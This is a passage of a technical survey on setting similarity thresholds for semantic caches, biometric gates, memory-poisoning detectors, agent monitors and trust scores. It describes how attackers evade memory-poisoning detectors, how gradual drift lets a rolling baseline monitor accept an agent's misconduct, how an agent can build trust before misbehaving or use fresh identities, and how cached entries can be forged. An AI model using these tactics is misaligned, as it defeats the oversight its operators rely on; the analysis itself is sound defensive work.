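In the invented example, suppose one input in ten is an impostor and a false acceptance does 100 times as much harm as a false rejection. The right side is then 11.1, which puts the threshold at about 0.815. The gate accepts 1.1% of impostors and rejects 24% of genuine inputs. If only one input in 1,000 is an impostor and the relative harms stay the same, the right side drops to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.737, so the gate accepts 23% of impostors. This setting minimises expected harm as long as impostors stay rare. However, an attacker who discovers that nearly one attempt in four succeeds has good reason to try more often, so a security gate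 shouldn't rely on a low π measured when there were few attacks.

Many teams choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of genuine inputs accepted minus the share of impostors accepted. This is the cost rule with the right side set to 1. It assumes that the cost of accepting an impostor equals the cost of rejecting a genuine input, once each is weighted by how often that kind of input occurs. An operator may never have checked this assumption.

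*A Measure-Theoretic Account of Semantic Caching* (Avdimetaj, 2026) assigns a cost of one unit to a model call and c units to a wrong answer. A semantic cache should then reuse an answer only if the chance that it is wrong is below 1/c. If a wrong answer costs as much as 20 model calls, for example, the limit is 5%. The limit applies to each query, so a cache that is wrong 4% of the time overall should still send a group of borderline queries to the model if it gets 30% of them wrong.

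The cost of a fresh answer also varies between requests. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) converts the estimated risk of reusing a cached answer into a price and calls the model when a fresh answer would cost no more than that. The system can therefore accept a higher risk when the fresh answer would be long and expensive.

Agents face a similar choice when they can replace several steps of reasoning with a stored result. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, calculate how reliable the stored result has to be. If fresh reasoning takes m steps and is right with probability a, and a mistake counts as much as L steps, reuse is worthwhile when the stored result is right with probability greater than a − (m − 1)/L. In their tests, the language model Qwen3-8B answered 31% of three-step questions correctly. If L is 20, a stored result needs to be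 right only a little more than 21% of the time, because the model's fresh reasoning is usually wrong.

The operator has to estimate a, and errors in that estimate carry over to the threshold. Zhou and colleagues considered a case where fresh reasoning is right 90% of the time, a memory is exactly at the break-even point, and the designer wants at most a 5% chance of trusting that memory. The actual chance was 34% when a was estimated from 20 runs, and still 8% with 1,000 runs.

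A single threshold can apply the cost rule only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. Avdimetaj points out that this condition fails when bad matches form a second cluster near the top of the range, and that a stricter threshold can then raise the share of wrong answers among those the cache serves. Frias's project set is an extreme case, because every weakened instruction in it scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

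### When hostile inputs are rare

A blocking gate can catch nearly every attack and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and the gate flags 95% of hostile requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are hostile and the gate flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of the 2,093 flagged requests, about 4.5%, are hostile.

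Catching all 100 attacks would raise the hostile share of flagged requests to only 4.8%. For half of the flagged requests to be hostile, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. A team that tests its gate on equal numbers of hostile and harmless requests won't notice the problem, because about 98% of the requests flagged in that test will be hostile.

Such a gate can still help reviewers choose which requests to inspect. A reviewer who checked every flagged request would find one attack in about 22 requests, compared with one in 1,000 without the gate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) recommends using its classifier to select cases for further checks, not to block actions by itself, because the classifier gave similar scores to attacks and to harmless messages that an agent had based on its memory.

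### One input against many entries

A gate that searches a store makes many comparisons for each input. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of N entries matches falsely is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, the stranger compared with 10,000 enrolled people has the 63% chance of a false match given earlier (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The chance is 1% with 100 entries and 9.5% with 1,000, and with 100,000 a false match is almost certain. To keep the risk for the whole store of 10,000 at 1%, the rate per comparison must be about one in a million. In the bell-curve example, that would raise the threshold from 0.886 to 0.938, and the gate would reject 96% of genuine inputs.

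Real entries are not independent. If many of them resemble one another, they tend to match the same strangers, which lowers the chance that a given stranger matches any entry. In a shop's cache, however, most queries concern the same few subjects, so a new query is likely to be close to many stored ones. The cache also serves only the closest entry, so a correct match can outrank a false one. The formula is therefore a rough guide for a cache, but Avdimetaj argues that its general warning holds. As a cache grows, queries find closer neighbours, including wrong ones, so an unchanged threshold can let the error rate rise along with the hit rate.

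Tests on isolated pairs miss this competition between entries. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders and ten rerankers (models that rescore the candidates an encoder finds) on 74,265 sentence pairs, 45% of which had the same meaning. They used two measures. The first, the area under a precision-recall curve, used the score of each labelled pair. The second used the highest-scoring candidate in the store, as a real cache would, and averaged the share of hits that were correct over all hit rates from 0% to 100%. The best encoder scored 0.833 on the labelled pairs but 0.445 on the cache measure. One of the team's own rerankers fell from 0.748 to 0.171.

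Part of the drop is unavoidable. Only 45% of the queries have a correct match, so a cache that answers everything must be wrong on the other 55%, and even a perfect ranking reaches only 0.809 on the cache measure. Baral and colleagues attribute the rest to scores that are poorly suited to a threshold decision. But stretching all the scores without changing their order leaves both measures the same, so a large part of the loss must come from wrong candidates that outrank right ones. The test also counts a hit as wrong if it finds a sentence other than the labelled one, even if that sentence would have been an acceptable match, which probably makes the results look worse than they are.

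### One cutoff on different encoders

As Tacheny found, encoders' scores differ in scale, so the same cutoff can block nothing on one encoder and everything on another. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) came across this in *Embedding Inference Attack*, which studies how an outsider can identify a search system's encoder from the documents the system returns. Knowing the encoder helps with other attacks, such as reconstructing private text from its embedding. As a defence, the researchers discarded documents whose cosine similarity to the query was below a minimum.

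The defence worked on average. When the system returned three documents per query, 1,249 of 7,433 test questions could each distinguish all 13 candidate encoders. That number fell to 1,247 with a cutoff of 0.25, 194 with 0.60 and eight with 0.75. The effect on ordinary search, tested with up to 1,000 documents returned per search, depended heavily on the encoder.

| Encoder | Documents returned at 0.50 | At 0.60 | At 0.75 | Relevant documents found with no cutoff | At 0.75 |
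|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998.6 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| gtr-t5-base | 1,000 | 999.5 | 36.8 | 97.9% | 76.9% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 435.8 | 132.7 | 11.9 | 96.5% | 39.4% |
| LaBSE | 47.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 54.2% | 0.1% |

With a similarity cutoff of 0.75, LaBSE returned practically nothing, while e5-large-v2 returned almost everything it did without one. Raelijohn and colleagues note that the cutoff did not affect search quality with e5-large-v2, but that is because it removed almost no documents. They conclude that operators should adapt the threshold to the encoder. An operator who copies a threshold from another system's documentation should at least check what share of ordinary inputs passes it.

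### Calibrating on known examples

Operators rarely know the two score curves, so they usually set a threshold from labelled examples. If they test the gate on the same examples, it looks better than it is. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* shows the size of this effect for a model trained to check borderline cache matches. When the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing all the results, the checker raised the hit rate on web search queries by up to 4.50 percentage points over a plain similarity threshold with the same error rate. When they picked it on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic, the best gain was 2.33 points. On Quora questions, the gain fell from 2.03 points to 0.87.

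Split-conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on false alarms using only clean examples. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) applies it to memory poisoning. The system examines the four memories that an agent retrieves for a query. It first scores them for signs of coordination, namely shared authors, close save times and matching context labels. If the score is high enough, it flags the batch. Otherwise, a language model estimates the probability that each memory is malicious, and the system flags the batch if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

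The conformal method sets the threshold for the language model's estimates. Suppose the model has scored 30 clean batches, and a new clean batch comes from the same source. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the second-highest of the 30 scores, the new batch exceeds it only by taking one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/31, or 6.5%. MemShield gives a general bound for N clean batches and a target rate α:

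probability of a false alarm ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

For α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082. With the 200 examples that Deshmukh and colleagues recommend for real use, it would be about 0.055. The bound holds for any shape of score curve and any language model used as the judge. It requires exchangeability, which means that the new batch and the calibration batches could have arrived in any order without changing the probabilities.

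The bound limits how often the judge flags harmless memories, but not how many hostile ones it misses. With Mistral-7B as judge, the clean scores clustered near 1, so calibration set the threshold to 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the judge flagged nothing, which satisfied the bound but caught no attacks. Llama-3.1-70B separated clean and poisoned scores better but still caught only 31% of poisoned batches.

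The coordination check caught 99% of poisoned batches by itself, and adding the judge left that figure at 99%. The check has no conformal bound, and attackers can adapt to it. Detection fell to 73% when they rotated author names, to 87% when they spread out the timestamps, and to 47% when they disguised all three signs. *MEMSAD* (2026), another detector for poisoned memories, also calibrates on clean data, with 50 examples in its main tests.

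The bound also doesn't cover the whole system. In the *MemShield* abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe the combined system as operating within the 0.082 bound, but its measured false alarm rate averaged 0.096 over 48 test configurations and exceeded 0.10 in 23 of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coordination check has its own threshold, which flags about 5% of clean batches, and those alarms add to the judge's. Each configuration also had only 30 clean batches, so a single false alarm moves the rate by more than three percentage points.

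MemShield reports 67.8% fewer judge calls, but this saving depends on how common attacks are. Each configuration contained 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones, and the coordination check filtered out almost all the poisoned ones before the judge ran. Clean batches that pass the check still go to the judge, so the saving would shrink to about 5% where nearly all memories are clean.

Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) calibrated a cache threshold on the first 10% of a stream of queries and left it unchanged. The queries arrived sorted by subject class, so the early ones did not represent the later ones. The cache's final error rate was 11.4 to 12.5 times the limit.

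### A threshold for each stored entry

A single threshold applies the same cutoff to every stored entry. Avdimetaj compares a question about resetting a password, whose answer suits dozens of rephrasings, with a question about an account balance, whose answer changes with the date or account. A threshold strict enough for the balance question would prevent most of the possible reuse of the password answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a single cutoff either allows errors above the limit or loses too many cache hits.

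*vCache*, by Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, lets the operator set an error limit δ and learns a separate rule for each cached entry. When the cache sends a query to the model, it checks whether the nearest stored answer would have been correct and records the result with the similarity. It fits an S-shaped curve to these records to estimate the chance of a correct answer at each similarity. With few records the curve is uncertain, so the cache uses a pessimistic estimate.

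The cache compares r, a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the stored answer is wrong, with a limit δ. If r is no greater than δ, the cache reuses the answer. Otherwise, it reuses the answer with probability δ/r and calls the model the rest of the time, so the chance of serving a wrong answer is at most r × δ/r = δ. For example, if δ is 1% and r is 5%, the cache serves the stored answer one time in five. The model calls supply new records, which may show that the entry is safer than it seemed.

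The guarantee holds if the S-shaped curve fits and the queries are independent draws from an unchanging mix. It also depends on how the cache judges correctness. If the cache only checks whether the stored answer agrees with the model's new one, a mistake the model makes both times counts as correct.

Avdimetaj cites vCache's own results of up to 12.5 times more hits and 26 times fewer errors than fixed thresholds. Other teams found it very cautious. With δ at 1%, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* measured a hit rate of only 1.2% on LmArena, a benchmark of chat prompts and paraphrases, with errors on 0.02% of requests. Cui and colleagues measured a hit rate of 16.4% on the same benchmark with their own reimplementation of vCache. One likely reason for the difference is that *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* stored every request as a new entry. This spreads the records over more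 entries, and each entry needs four records of its own before it can serve anything.

Cui and colleagues found that vCache used only 12–55% of its permitted errors on three public query streams. In 33–64% of its decisions, the nearest entry had fewer than four records. Their system, Surplus, shares records among paraphrases of the same question and sorts queries into 48 risk levels. It serves cached answers at the safest levels first, then adds riskier levels until the estimated error rate approaches the limit. It also sends a random share of would-be hits to the model as an audit. If it audited 5% of them, it would serve 19 hits for each one it audited, so each wrong answer it found would represent 19 that it had served. This estimate is correct on average regardless of the order in which queries arrive.

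| Hit rate with a 1% error limit | vCache | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| Web search queries | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Classification prompts sorted by class | 38.9% | 36.4% |

In the developers' own tests, Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of stream and limit, vCache in 14, and a fixed threshold of 0.99 in ten. The developers also report that human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark labels for search queries, so users might see more errors than a measured rate of 1% suggests.

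### The floor on false reuse

Sometimes even the strictest threshold leaves too many errors. Avdimetaj proves this for cases in which some pairs of queries have the highest possible similarity but different correct answers. These pairs pass every threshold that lets anything through. If 2% of the pairs at the top of the similarity range need different answers, raising the threshold will reduce the number of hits, but about 2% of the remaining hits will still be wrong.

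Avdimetaj's paper contains no experiments, but the results in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* allow a rough check. Dividing the error rates by the hit rates gives the share of served answers that were wrong.

| Threshold | Chat prompts served from cache | Wrong among those served | Search queries served from cache | Wrong among those served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 40.1% |
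| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7.1% | 28.1% | 16.6% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |

For chat prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits without making the remaining ones safer. The theorem predicts this pattern, but the result does not prove that there is a floor, because the benchmark's labels are least reliable for very similar queries and some of the supposed errors may have been acceptable answers. For search queries, the share of wrong answers was still falling at 0.99.

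Avdimetaj estimates an error floor of about 2% for one set of assumed values and suggests that deployed caches may already be close to their floors, since practitioners report similar error rates. This suggestion is speculative because the assumed values don't come from those caches. The theorem also strictly applies only to pairs that the score cannot tell apart. An encoder that gives a reversal a cosine of 0.9997 still leaves a tiny gap, although a threshold set within that gap would reject almost every paraphrase.

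Exact collisions occur when the correct answer depends on something outside the text. If two customers type the same question about their account balance, their questions have identical embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 1, but need different answers. A better encoder cannot separate them. The cache has to check which customer is asking, or send all such questions to the model.

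## How scores and thresholds change over time

An operator sets a threshold using the scores a gate produces at one moment. If the encoder, traffic, store or users later change, the same threshold lets through a different mix of good and bad inputs. The software raises no error, because every comparison still returns a valid score.

| What changes | Error that usually rises | What an operator would see |
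|---|---|---|
| A new encoder gives higher scores | False acceptance | The share of inputs that pass jumps on the day of the upgrade |
| The store mixes embeddings from two encoders | False rejection | Old entries stop matching, even for identical text |
| Traffic moves to new subjects | Wrong matches among those accepted | Often nothing, unless someone checks a sample of accepted inputs |
| The store grows | False acceptance, or false rejection if the operator raises the threshold to compensate | The hit rate creeps up |
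| Faces and voices age | False rejection | Owners have to retry more often |

### Replacing the encoder

Tacheny's comparison of six encoders showed that upgrading the encoder can make a strict threshold loose. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) gives an example from semantic caching. The researchers used a cosine threshold of 0.55 with the encoder MiniLM, about the median similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour. With gte-base, two random queries had an average similarity of 0.69 to 0.76, so at 0.55 almost any stored answer would have matched almost any query. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.85, the corresponding median for gte-base.

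Matching the medians needs no labelled examples and keeps the hit rate roughly steady through an upgrade, but it does not check whether the hits are right. According to the paper, its calibration doesn't establish that either threshold permits valid reuse. A badly chosen old threshold would therefore carry over to the new encoder.

Calibration against human ratings fixes more of the problem, but some decisions still change. In Tacheny's tests, calibration cut the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same sentence pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. The rest comes from pairs that the encoders rank differently, which no rescaling can reconcile. Depending on the encoders, they disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases.

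Upgrading the embedding model also leaves the store with a mix of old and new embeddings until the operator has re-encoded every entry. *IVF-TQ* (2026) compared old and new embeddings of the same passages from a search benchmark. The cosine similarity was 0.51 when the twelve-layer version of MiniLM replaced a six-layer version, and 0.24 when bge-small replaced it. A cache with a threshold of 0.80 would therefore usually miss a stored question that had not been re-encoded, even if a user repeated it word for word.

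A system can avoid that comparison by searching the old entries with the old encoder and the new ones with the new encoder, but it then has to merge two lists of scores. *PoTAS* (2026) compared each query's highest score before and after an upgrade. When UniME replaced CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, the two sets of scores hardly overlapped and the new ones were consistently higher. In a merged list, re-encoded entries would outrank the others whether or not they were right. The mismatch was smaller for an upgrade within one family of models and nearly vanished in text-to-text search, but the paper tested only one example of each kind of upgrade.

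*RELAY* (2026) measured how often the top result was correct while stored entries were being re-embedded with a new encoder. In an upgrade from CLIP to an encoder from the Qwen family, accuracy was 59.7% at the start and 69.2% once every entry had been re-embedded, but it fell as low as 36.6% in between. Tests run only before and after the migration would have missed this drop. Rescaling the scores, without changing the embeddings, kept accuracy from falling below 59.0%. Two upgrades that started from a Qwen encoder lost at most 0.2 percentage points along the way, even without rescaling.

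Saving the encoder's version with each embedding lets the operator find entries that still need re-encoding. Running a fixed set of labelled pairs through the gate before and after an encoder upgrade shows whether the threshold still classifies them correctly.

### Changing traffic and growing stores

Inputs on new subjects can make a gate less reliable even if the encoder and the threshold stay the same. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.775 accepts 93.3% of genuine inputs and 6.7% of impostors. For a cache, an impostor is a query whose nearest stored answer is wrong. If one query in ten is an impostor, 0.8% of the answers served are wrong. After a product launch brings in unfamiliar questions, impostors might make up half of all queries, and 6.7% of the answers served would be wrong. The hit rate would fall from 85% to 50%, so anyone watching only the hit rate might conclude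 that the cache had become stricter.

A random audit of hits, like the one in Cui and colleagues' Surplus, would reveal the rise in errors. Ordinary traffic rarely changes as abruptly as their stream sorted by subject, so measurements of gradual topic shifts would be more useful to most operators.

An operator can raise the threshold to offset the extra false matches in a growing store, but the gate then rejects more genuine inputs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) measured this trade-off for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, holding false positives at 1% of searches while the number of enrolled people grew from 640,000 to 12 million. For every algorithm, misses rose considerably less with this growth than with up to 18 years of ageing.

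### Ageing faces and voices

To test the effect of ageing, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. A better algorithm therefore keeps old photos usable for longer, but the researchers conclude that only scheduled re-capture, as with passport renewal, can mitigate ageing.

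In *VoxAging*, Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected weekly recordings of 293 people over periods of up to 17 years. Over ten years, the equal error rate of a face recogniser on the English speakers rose from 0.31% to 1.52%, while that of the voice model that did best on a standard benchmark rose from 2.89% to 3.87%. The face recogniser's error rate rose proportionally more, but after ten years it was still lower than that of any of the seven voice models at the start. Results for Mandarin speakers were worse, with the same voice model's error rate rising from 10.52% to 13.72% in four years.

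Equal error rates understate the problem for a gate with a fixed threshold, because each rate is calculated using a threshold chosen for that time span. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work in which genuine speakers' scores fell over time while impostors' scores stayed stable. A fixed threshold therefore rejects genuine speakers more often as time passes, without accepting more impostors. In a sample of ten English and ten Mandarin speakers, average similarity to the enrolled voice fell below 0.5 after about ten years for the English speakers and about eight for the Mandarin speakers.

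The decline was also larger for women, whose equal error rate rose by 2.62 percentage points over ten years, compared with 0.55 for men. A single re-enrolment schedule would therefore leave women with more rejections. The recordings come from public video channels, so some of the decline may reflect new microphones and rooms.

*Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) studied compact templates that represent a face as a string of bits. Ageing changed about 1 bit per decade in 64-bit templates (1.6%) and 2.3 bits per decade in 128-bit templates (1.8%). The paper suggests re-enrolling people every five to ten years.

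### Templates that update themselves

Many systems add newly accepted samples to a user's template so that the user doesn't have to re-enrol. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how an impostor can exploit this. The attacker presents a series of disguised images that lie between the attacker's face and the owner's in the encoder's space. The system accepts each image because it is close enough to the current template, and adding it to the template widens the range of images the system will accept next. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without a disguise.

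The attacker in this study had one photo of the owner and physical access to the camera. In the main tests, the attacker also knew the encoder. For the disguise, the researchers digitally added patterned glasses to photos. They tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs against three encoders, with ten enrolled images per victim. An attack succeeded when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised photos.

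| What the system compares a new image with | Success after 1 accepted image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| A learned boundary around the stored images | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| The closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Geometry helps explain the gap between the top and bottom rows. Suppose a template holds ten embeddings and the system accepts anything within a distance r of their average. Adding one sample at the edge of the accepted region moves the average by r/11. Adding ten in a row, each at the new edge in the same direction, moves it by r × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/20), or about 0.67r. If the system instead accepts anything within r of any stored embedding, a single sample at the edge extends the accepted region by r in that direction.

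Giving recent images more weight helps a template follow an ageing face, but it also speeds up the attack. With the closest-image rule, this weighting raised the attack's success rate after one image to 86–98%.

The owner would have noticed little, since the system went on accepting the owner and rejecting other strangers almost as before. In an earlier attack, a system that discarded old samples rejected its owner more than 90% of the time after ten injected images. Keeping every sample protects the owner's access, but it also means that the owner no longer gets rejections as a warning of the attack.

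An attacker who did not know the encoder had to prepare the images on a different one, and success after ten images fell to between 5% and 30%. Even then, the attacker used information gathered from the target system to judge which images the system would accept. No one tested the glasses in front of a real camera.

Lovisotto and colleagues also built a detector that measures the angle between successive template updates, because an attacker's samples all shift the template in the same direction. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injected image. At that point, a system using the average still accepted under 6% of the attacker's undisguised photos, but many attacks would already have succeeded under the closest-image rule.

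At the same setting, the detector also flagged 5–8% of honest updates. The equal error rate rose to 11–15% for people who sometimes wore glasses or sunglasses. The simulated attack images arrived one after another, but on a real phone the owner's updates could fall between them and break up the pattern. A stricter but less convenient option is to require proof of identity before each update, as Windows Hello did at the time by asking for a PIN or password.

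### Rolling baselines for agents

A monitor that learns what is normal for an agent can gradually begin to classify misconduct as normal. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that moved from mostly safe tools to riskier ones over 250 steps, with safe tools falling from 75% of its calls to 15%. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so the rule-based check recorded no violations.

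One monitor compared the agent's tool use with its recent history. Its score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 by the end, as the new behaviour became part of that history. Another monitor compared tool use with a fixed snapshot from the first 50 steps. Its score kept rising and passed the alarm level of 0.20 at step 256.

The rolling score nevertheless ended above the frozen one, which reached only 0.217. The two scores use different formulas, so this run doesn't show which monitor would have given the better warning. The frozen monitor also had only a narrow margin between scores before and during the drift, because an earlier stretch had already scored 0.154. Fernandez expects the rolling score to approach zero if an agent keeps its new habits for long enough, which follows from the design but was not measured in this run.

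The change in this simulation was scheduled, not caused by an attacker. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could cause drift in a greenhouse, where an anomaly detector retrains on recent data to keep up with growing plants. The attacker could introduce small, slowly increasing anomalies until the detector treats dangerous conditions as normal. The paper analyses this threat without measuring an attack, but the same reasoning applies to any rolling baseline, including the one in the memory detector MEMSAD. A frozen baseline resists this kind of manipulation, but it raises alarms when an agent's duties legitimately change, and someone then has to approve a new snapshot.

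### Trust earned and spent

A trust score based on conduct is designed to change, and an agent can behave well to raise its score so that it can misbehave later. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store shared by several agents in which consistent writes raise an agent's score by up to 0.01 and flagged content lowers it by up to 0.03. The system blocks an agent from writing or deleting when its score is below 0.3.

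In an illustrative example with those numbers, constant steps and a starting score of 0.5, 30 clean writes raise an agent's score to 0.8. The agent can then make 17 flagged writes, the last of which lowers its score to 0.29 and gets it blocked. An agent that makes three clean writes for each flagged one can continue indefinitely, because the clean writes restore what the flagged write subtracts.

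This assumes that the filter flags every hostile write. If it flags only a share q of them, and hostile writes make up a share h of the total, the average change in the score per write is

0.01 × (1 − hq) − 0.03 × hq = 0.01 − 0.04hq

The score holds steady when hq, the share of writes that are both hostile and caught, is 0.25. If the filter catches half of all hostile writes, an agent can make half of its writes hostile and keep its score steady. If the filter catches a quarter or less, all of the agent's writes can be hostile and it will on average lose no trust, because each missed write counts as clean.

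Bhardwaj's own rule starts agents at 1.0 and divides each change in score by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals the agent has accumulated. This stops the score from swinging wildly, but it also means that later offences lower the score less. If the score cannot exceed 1, a new agent can make about 27 flagged writes before the system blocks it, while an agent with 1,000 clean writes can make about 290.

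The published test of a "sleeper" agent used a different formula, in which trust is the share of good evidence in an agent's record. The agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to inject contradictory content. By operation 200, its score was 0.249, which is below the threshold. But if each hostile operation counted equally, roughly 75 of the 100 would have gone through before the score fell below it. All the agents in the test were synthetic.

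### Fresh identities and false endorsements

An agent with a bad record can also abandon it and register under another name. In the illustrative example, every new identity starts with a score of 0.5 and can make seven flagged writes before the system blocks it. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) cites work on this problem, known as whitewashing or cheap pseudonyms, and on the Sybil attack, in which one party operates many identities at once.

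*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an agent registers many identities to raise its own reputation. The system treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust and cannot detect that all the endorsements come from the same agent.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains. Between January and May 2026, it attracted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three chains. Its registry bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent, but the owner can still rate it from a new account for the price of a transaction fee.

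With ratings limited to a maximum of 100, the number of top ratings needed to lift an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a threshold τ is

k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

If ratings are capped at 100, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs at least four more to reach an average of 90. The median agent needed only one, because many agents had few ratings or already had high ones. Submitting one rating cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The actual registry imposes no practical limit on rating values, so a single rating can also ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

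At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59–91% of reviewers as probable Sybils because their accounts had received their first funds from a common source. Shared funding doesn't prove that accounts are Sybils, since unrelated customers of one exchange or platform could also have a common source. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have had no ratings left. The standard warns against averaging all ratings and relies on users to select reviewers they trust, but the services meant to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

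Ratings tied to payments are more expensive to fake. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, used records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million. They rated a provider through chains of payments connecting it to accounts the buyer already deals with. One version calculates the maximum flow along these chains, which limits the effect of payments among fake accounts to what their links to the buyer's network can carry. In simulations covering 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as with a standard rule based on similar buyers' choices. A new provider with no connection to the buyer's network has no payment chain to support a rating, even if it is honest.

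### What the remedies cost newcomers

Designers can make trust slower to gain, quicker to lose or harder to store up. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time in the illustrative example. The last column assumes that the filter wrongly flags 2% of honest writes.

| Rule | Flagged writes a new identity can make | Flagged writes after 30 clean ones | Share of flagged writes an agent can sustain | Honest newcomers blocked within ten writes |
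|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 7 | 17 | 25% | Almost none |
| Score capped at 0.6 | 7 | 11 | 25% | Almost none |
| Newcomers start at 0.3 | 1 | 11 | 25% | 6% |
| Loss of 0.30 per flagged write | 1 | 2 | 3.2% | 18% |

The cap does not disadvantage newcomers, but it only limits how much trust an agent can accumulate. A low starting score makes fresh identities less useful, but it also penalises newcomers for the filter's mistakes. Of these changes, only the steep loss reduces the share of hostile writes an agent can sustain. It is also the hardest on honest newcomers, because one mistaken flag in their first ten writes blocks them. If the filter's false alarm rate rose above 3.2%, even established honest agents would lose trust on average.

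*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a score that takes into account how short an agent's record is. The basic score is the share of an agent's past outputs that an outside check found correct, or 0.5 if the agent has no record. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson bound), which is n/(n + 3.84) for a perfect record of n outputs. An agent with three correct outputs out of three scores only 0.44, and it needs 35 out of 35 to reach 0.90.

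This makes a new identity much less useful, but it does little to stop an established agent from exploiting the trust it has built up. After 1,000 correct outputs, an agent could produce about 215 wrong ones before its score fell below 0.8.

The proposal also moves scores halfway back towards 0.5 every 30 days. An agent that earned 0.9 and then went quiet would have 0.7 a month later, so it couldn't keep its high score indefinitely. Bad scores recover in the same way. The illustrative agent blocked at 0.29 would pass 0.3 again in just over two days without doing anything.

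*AgentReputation* (2026) keeps trust separate for each field, so an agent trusted for debugging isn't automatically trusted for security audits. An attacker has to earn trust in the field it wants to harm, but an honest agent that takes on a new kind of work also has to start again as a newcomer.

Requiring human re-approval can stop an agent from offsetting each flagged write with three clean ones. The system could count flags separately from the score and require a review after every fifth flag, however many clean writes came in between. At a 2% false alarm rate, an honest agent would need about four reviews per 1,000 writes. The count must be tied to the person or company behind the agent, or a new name would reset it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends binding each agent to a human principal in a way that other agents can check, which would also reveal when several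 endorsements come from agents with the same owner.

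## Inputs built to match a stored entry

A semantic cache can match a query with the wrong entry by accident or because an attacker arranged it. The cache stores each new query with the model's answer, so anyone who can ask a question can add an entry. The attacker needs a query that makes the model produce a chosen answer and has an embedding close to that of a question other people will ask. When someone asks that question, the cache returns the attacker's answer without running the model.

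### Why similar keys collide

A hash function turns data of any length into a short key of fixed length. There are more possible inputs than keys, so some inputs must share a key, and this is called a collision. Cryptographic hash functions make collisions very hard to find through the avalanche effect, in which a tiny change to the input changes the output unpredictably. Under one strict version of this requirement, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with 50% probability. Someone searching for a collision therefore can't tell whether the last attempt came close.

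*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the key in a semantic cache has to behave in the opposite way to a cryptographic hash, which changes completely when the text changes slightly. "How do I reset my password?" and "I need to reset my password" should match, so a small change in wording must move the embedding only slightly. An attacker who can compute embeddings can therefore check whether each edit has brought a query closer to its target, and approach the target in small steps. The same feedback helps attackers who write passages for an agent's memory search or imitate a face or voice. Using a cryptographic hash of the text as the key would remove this feedback, but the cache would then match only queries that were identical character for character.

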